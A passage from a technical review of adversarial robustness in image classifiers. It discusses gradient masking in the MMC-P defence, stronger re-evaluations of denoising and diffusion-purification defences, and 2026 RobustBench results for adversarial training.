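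TRADES and noise300 both reduce accuracy. On the Wide-ResNet, their error rates are almost equal (19.37% and 19.09%), but TRADES's perturbations are more than twice as long (0.725 compared with 0.320). The milder versions of Li and colleagues' defence are more accurate than TRADES, and the table has no adversarially trained network of similar accuracy to compare them with.

The second reason, that PCA is too rough, is plausible too. If the tangent space at an image has 20 dimensions, a gradient spread evenly over the 300 main directions has only 6.7% of its squared length in that space. So the noise300 network could still leak badly within those 300 directions. A high α₃₀₀ is also less informative for this network than for others, because its training erased or scrambled exactly the directions that count as the leak in α₃₀₀.

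PCA doesn't show which reason matters more. TRADES may have moved the errors that lie along the manifold farther away, which would mean the leak is only part of what makes a network fragile. Or it may have reduced a leak within the 300 directions, in which case the PCA proportion can't reliably rank defences.

### A defence that weakens under more attack steps

Li and colleagues also combined the projection with the Max-Mahalanobis centre (MMC) loss, which *Rethinking Softmax Cross-Entropy Loss for Adversarial Robustness* (Pang, Xu and colleagues, 2019) proposed as a replacement for the usual training loss. A network turns each image into a list of numbers called features. The MMC loss uses one fixed point in feature space for each class, with the points as far apart as possible, and trains the network to place each image near the point for its class. The network assigns a new image to the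 class with the nearest point.

The combination, called MMC-P, trains on images projected onto 500 or 300 directions, with no added noise. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 when PGD, the repeated gradient attack, can change each pixel value by up to 8/255.

| Training | No attack | 10 steps | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.5% | 3.9% | 3.8% |
| MMC | 92.5% | 25.6% | 9.2% |
| MMC-P-500 | 90.3% | 42.5% | 24.9% |
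| MMC-P-300 | 87.9% | 43.9% | 29.2% |
| Adversarial training | 84.0% | 50.5% | 48.9% |
| MMC and adversarial training | 83.3% | 54.2% | 51.1% |

MMC-P-300 is less than 7 percentage points behind adversarial training under a 10-step attack, but almost 20 points behind under a 50-step attack. Each step was 2/255 in both attacks, so 10 steps were enough to reach the limit of 8/255. The shorter attack must therefore have failed because it hadn't yet found the right direction. This suggests that the gradients of MMC networks don't reliably point toward the decision boundary, which is a form of gradient masking.

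Fifty steps may not be enough either. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports that a different defence had 20% accuracy after 50 attack steps and 10% after 250. Repeating the attack and adding a different kind of attack reduced its accuracy to 0%. Li and colleagues' 50-step attack also missed some errors. It left the ordinary network with 3.8% accuracy when it aimed for any wrong label, but 0% when it aimed for a particular one.

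The l2 results in Li and colleagues' supplement raise the same doubt. With perturbations of length 1, the accuracy of MMC-P-300 fell from 43.3% after 10 attack steps to 28.8% after 50. At length 3, its accuracy was still 19.7%. For a DenseNet trained on images with the same projection but the usual loss, the mean length of the adversarial perturbations was only 0.256. Either the MMC loss made some images far more robust, or the attack failed to find their nearest misclassified points.

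Attacks on the MMC loss itself support the second explanation. Tramèr and colleagues found that the highest class score in an MMC network was usually near 0 and the others near −200. Such large gaps mask the gradient, as in defensive distillation. Dividing the scores by a large constant broke defensive distillation, but it reduced the MMC network's accuracy only from 24% to 18%.

Tramèr and colleagues then changed the attack's objective so that it moved the image's features directly towards the point for each wrong class in turn, rather than following the gradient of the probabilities. The new attack reduced accuracy to less than 0.5% with changes of up to 0.031 (almost exactly 8/255).

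The AutoAttack paper, *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*, gives a similar result. The MMC network had a reported accuracy of 31.4% under attack, and AutoAttack reduced it to 0%. The AutoAttack component that follows the gradient of the usual loss left accuracy at 89.48%, while one that uses no gradient reduced it to 35.82%. Attacks that use the gradient are usually stronger, so this is a clear sign of gradient masking. With adversarial training added, the MMC network kept 43.48% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with a reported 55.0%.

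Li and colleagues used a stronger loss in their attacks than Pang and colleagues did, so they reported lower accuracy for MMC. But their lowest figure at this limit, 9.2%, is still well above the accuracy that remained under the later attacks. Neither re-evaluation included MMC-P, so its 29.2% is best read as an upper bound. The projection may provide some real robustness, since it also lengthened perturbations in networks trained without MMC.

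### The ImageNet ensemble with a denoiser

One of the defended networks in Li and colleagues' comparison of eight ImageNet networks, the ensemble labelled "hgd", had been broken two years earlier. It uses a denoising network to clean each image before classification. In *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*, Athalye and Carlini (2018) ran ordinary PGD through the denoiser and classifier together, with changes of up to 4/255, and reduced accuracy to 0%.

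The defence had looked strong because its original tests assumed an attacker who didn't know about the denoiser. Li and colleagues' measurements are consistent with the break. The mean l2 perturbation they found was 0.540, whereas changing every value of a 224 × 224 picture by 4/255 gives an l2 length of about 6. The ensemble also had one of the lowest values of α₄₀₀ in the comparison, so its fragility isn't evidence against the gradient leaking hypothesis.

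### Cleaning images with a diffusion model

Other defences, such as Defense-GAN, don't change the classifier and instead try to remove the normal component of a perturbation from the image. Diffusion purification adds enough random noise to mask the perturbation, then uses a diffusion model to remove the noise step by step. Too little noise leaves the perturbation in place, and too much erases the content of the image.

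To compute an exact gradient, an attacker has to backpropagate through every denoising step, which takes a lot of memory. Many early tests therefore used backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which can ignore the denoising when it computes the gradient. Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, instead used a shortened process that removes the same amount of noise in fewer steps, so the attacker can compute a gradient through the whole defence. They also averaged the gradient over 20 random runs. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 with changes of up to 8/255.

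| Defence | BPDA | Strongest attack with gradients through the defence |
|---|---|---|
| DiffPure (diffusion) | 81.45% | 46.84% |
| ADP (similar to diffusion) | 66.91% | 33.48% |
| GDMP (diffusion) | 75.59% | 24.06% |
| DISCO (not diffusion) | 47.18% | 0% |

AutoAttack also overestimated the robustness of these defences, giving accuracies of 63.60% for DiffPure and 59.53% for ADP. *ADBM* (2024) attacked DiffPure with the full gradient and many random runs, and measured 45.83%, close to Lee and Kim's figure.

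*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) explains why BPDA fails here. Unlike simple filters and image compression, diffusion purifiers make large, structured changes even to clean images, so an attack can't safely ignore them. The paper also found that purification rarely restores the original image and more often weakens or redirects the perturbation, so projection onto the data manifold is an idealised description of these defences.

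DiffPure's remaining 46% is an improvement on the 0% of an undefended network, though a stronger attack might reduce it further. It is not comparable with higher figures from weaker tests. *TARO* (2026), for example, reports 88.56% for a newer purification method, but its attack took 20 steps, compared with 200 in Lee and Kim's, and used a one-step approximation of the gradient through the purifier. GDMP's fall from 75.59% to 24.06% shows how much a better gradient can matter.

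Evaluation is still inconsistent. *AMRM-Pure* (2026) acknowledges that AutoAttack tends to overestimate the robustness of diffusion defences and that PGD with averaging is more effective, but it still uses AutoAttack, with full gradients, to allow comparison with adversarial training. *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (2026) makes exact gradients more practical by recomputing intermediate results instead of storing them, so memory use does not grow with the number of purification steps. It also warns that testing a random defence with too few runs can give unreliable results.

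### Adversarial training in 2026

Adversarial training remains ahead of these alternatives under strong evaluation. RobustBench, a public ranking of defended networks, listed the following results for CIFAR-10 in April 2026, again with changes of up to 8/255:

| Network | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.78% | 0% |
| Early adversarial training (2018) | 87.14% | 44.04% |
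| TRADES (2019) | 84.92% | 53.08% |
| Highest-ranked network (2024) | 93.68% | 73.71% |

The ranking does not include Li and colleagues' defence. DiffPure's accuracy under attack is close to that of the earliest network in the table and far below the leader's.

The leading network is much larger than the others in the table and was trained on an additional 300 million synthetic images. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (June 2026) still listed it first. A close competitor scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, a standard suite of attacks, but 73.10% under an attack adapted to its design. A standard suite can therefore overestimate the robustness of even the best defences.

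More classes make the problem harder. On CIFAR-100, the top-ranked network on RobustBench was 75.22% accurate without an attack and 42.66% accurate under Melamed and colleagues' MALT attack.

Making a network robust also still reduces its accuracy on unaltered images. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared 41 robust CIFAR-10 networks with ordinary networks of the same architecture and found that the robust ones were on average 7.9 percentage points less accurate. The ten most robust CIFAR-10 networks averaged 93.65% accuracy, while the best ordinary network reached 99.5%.
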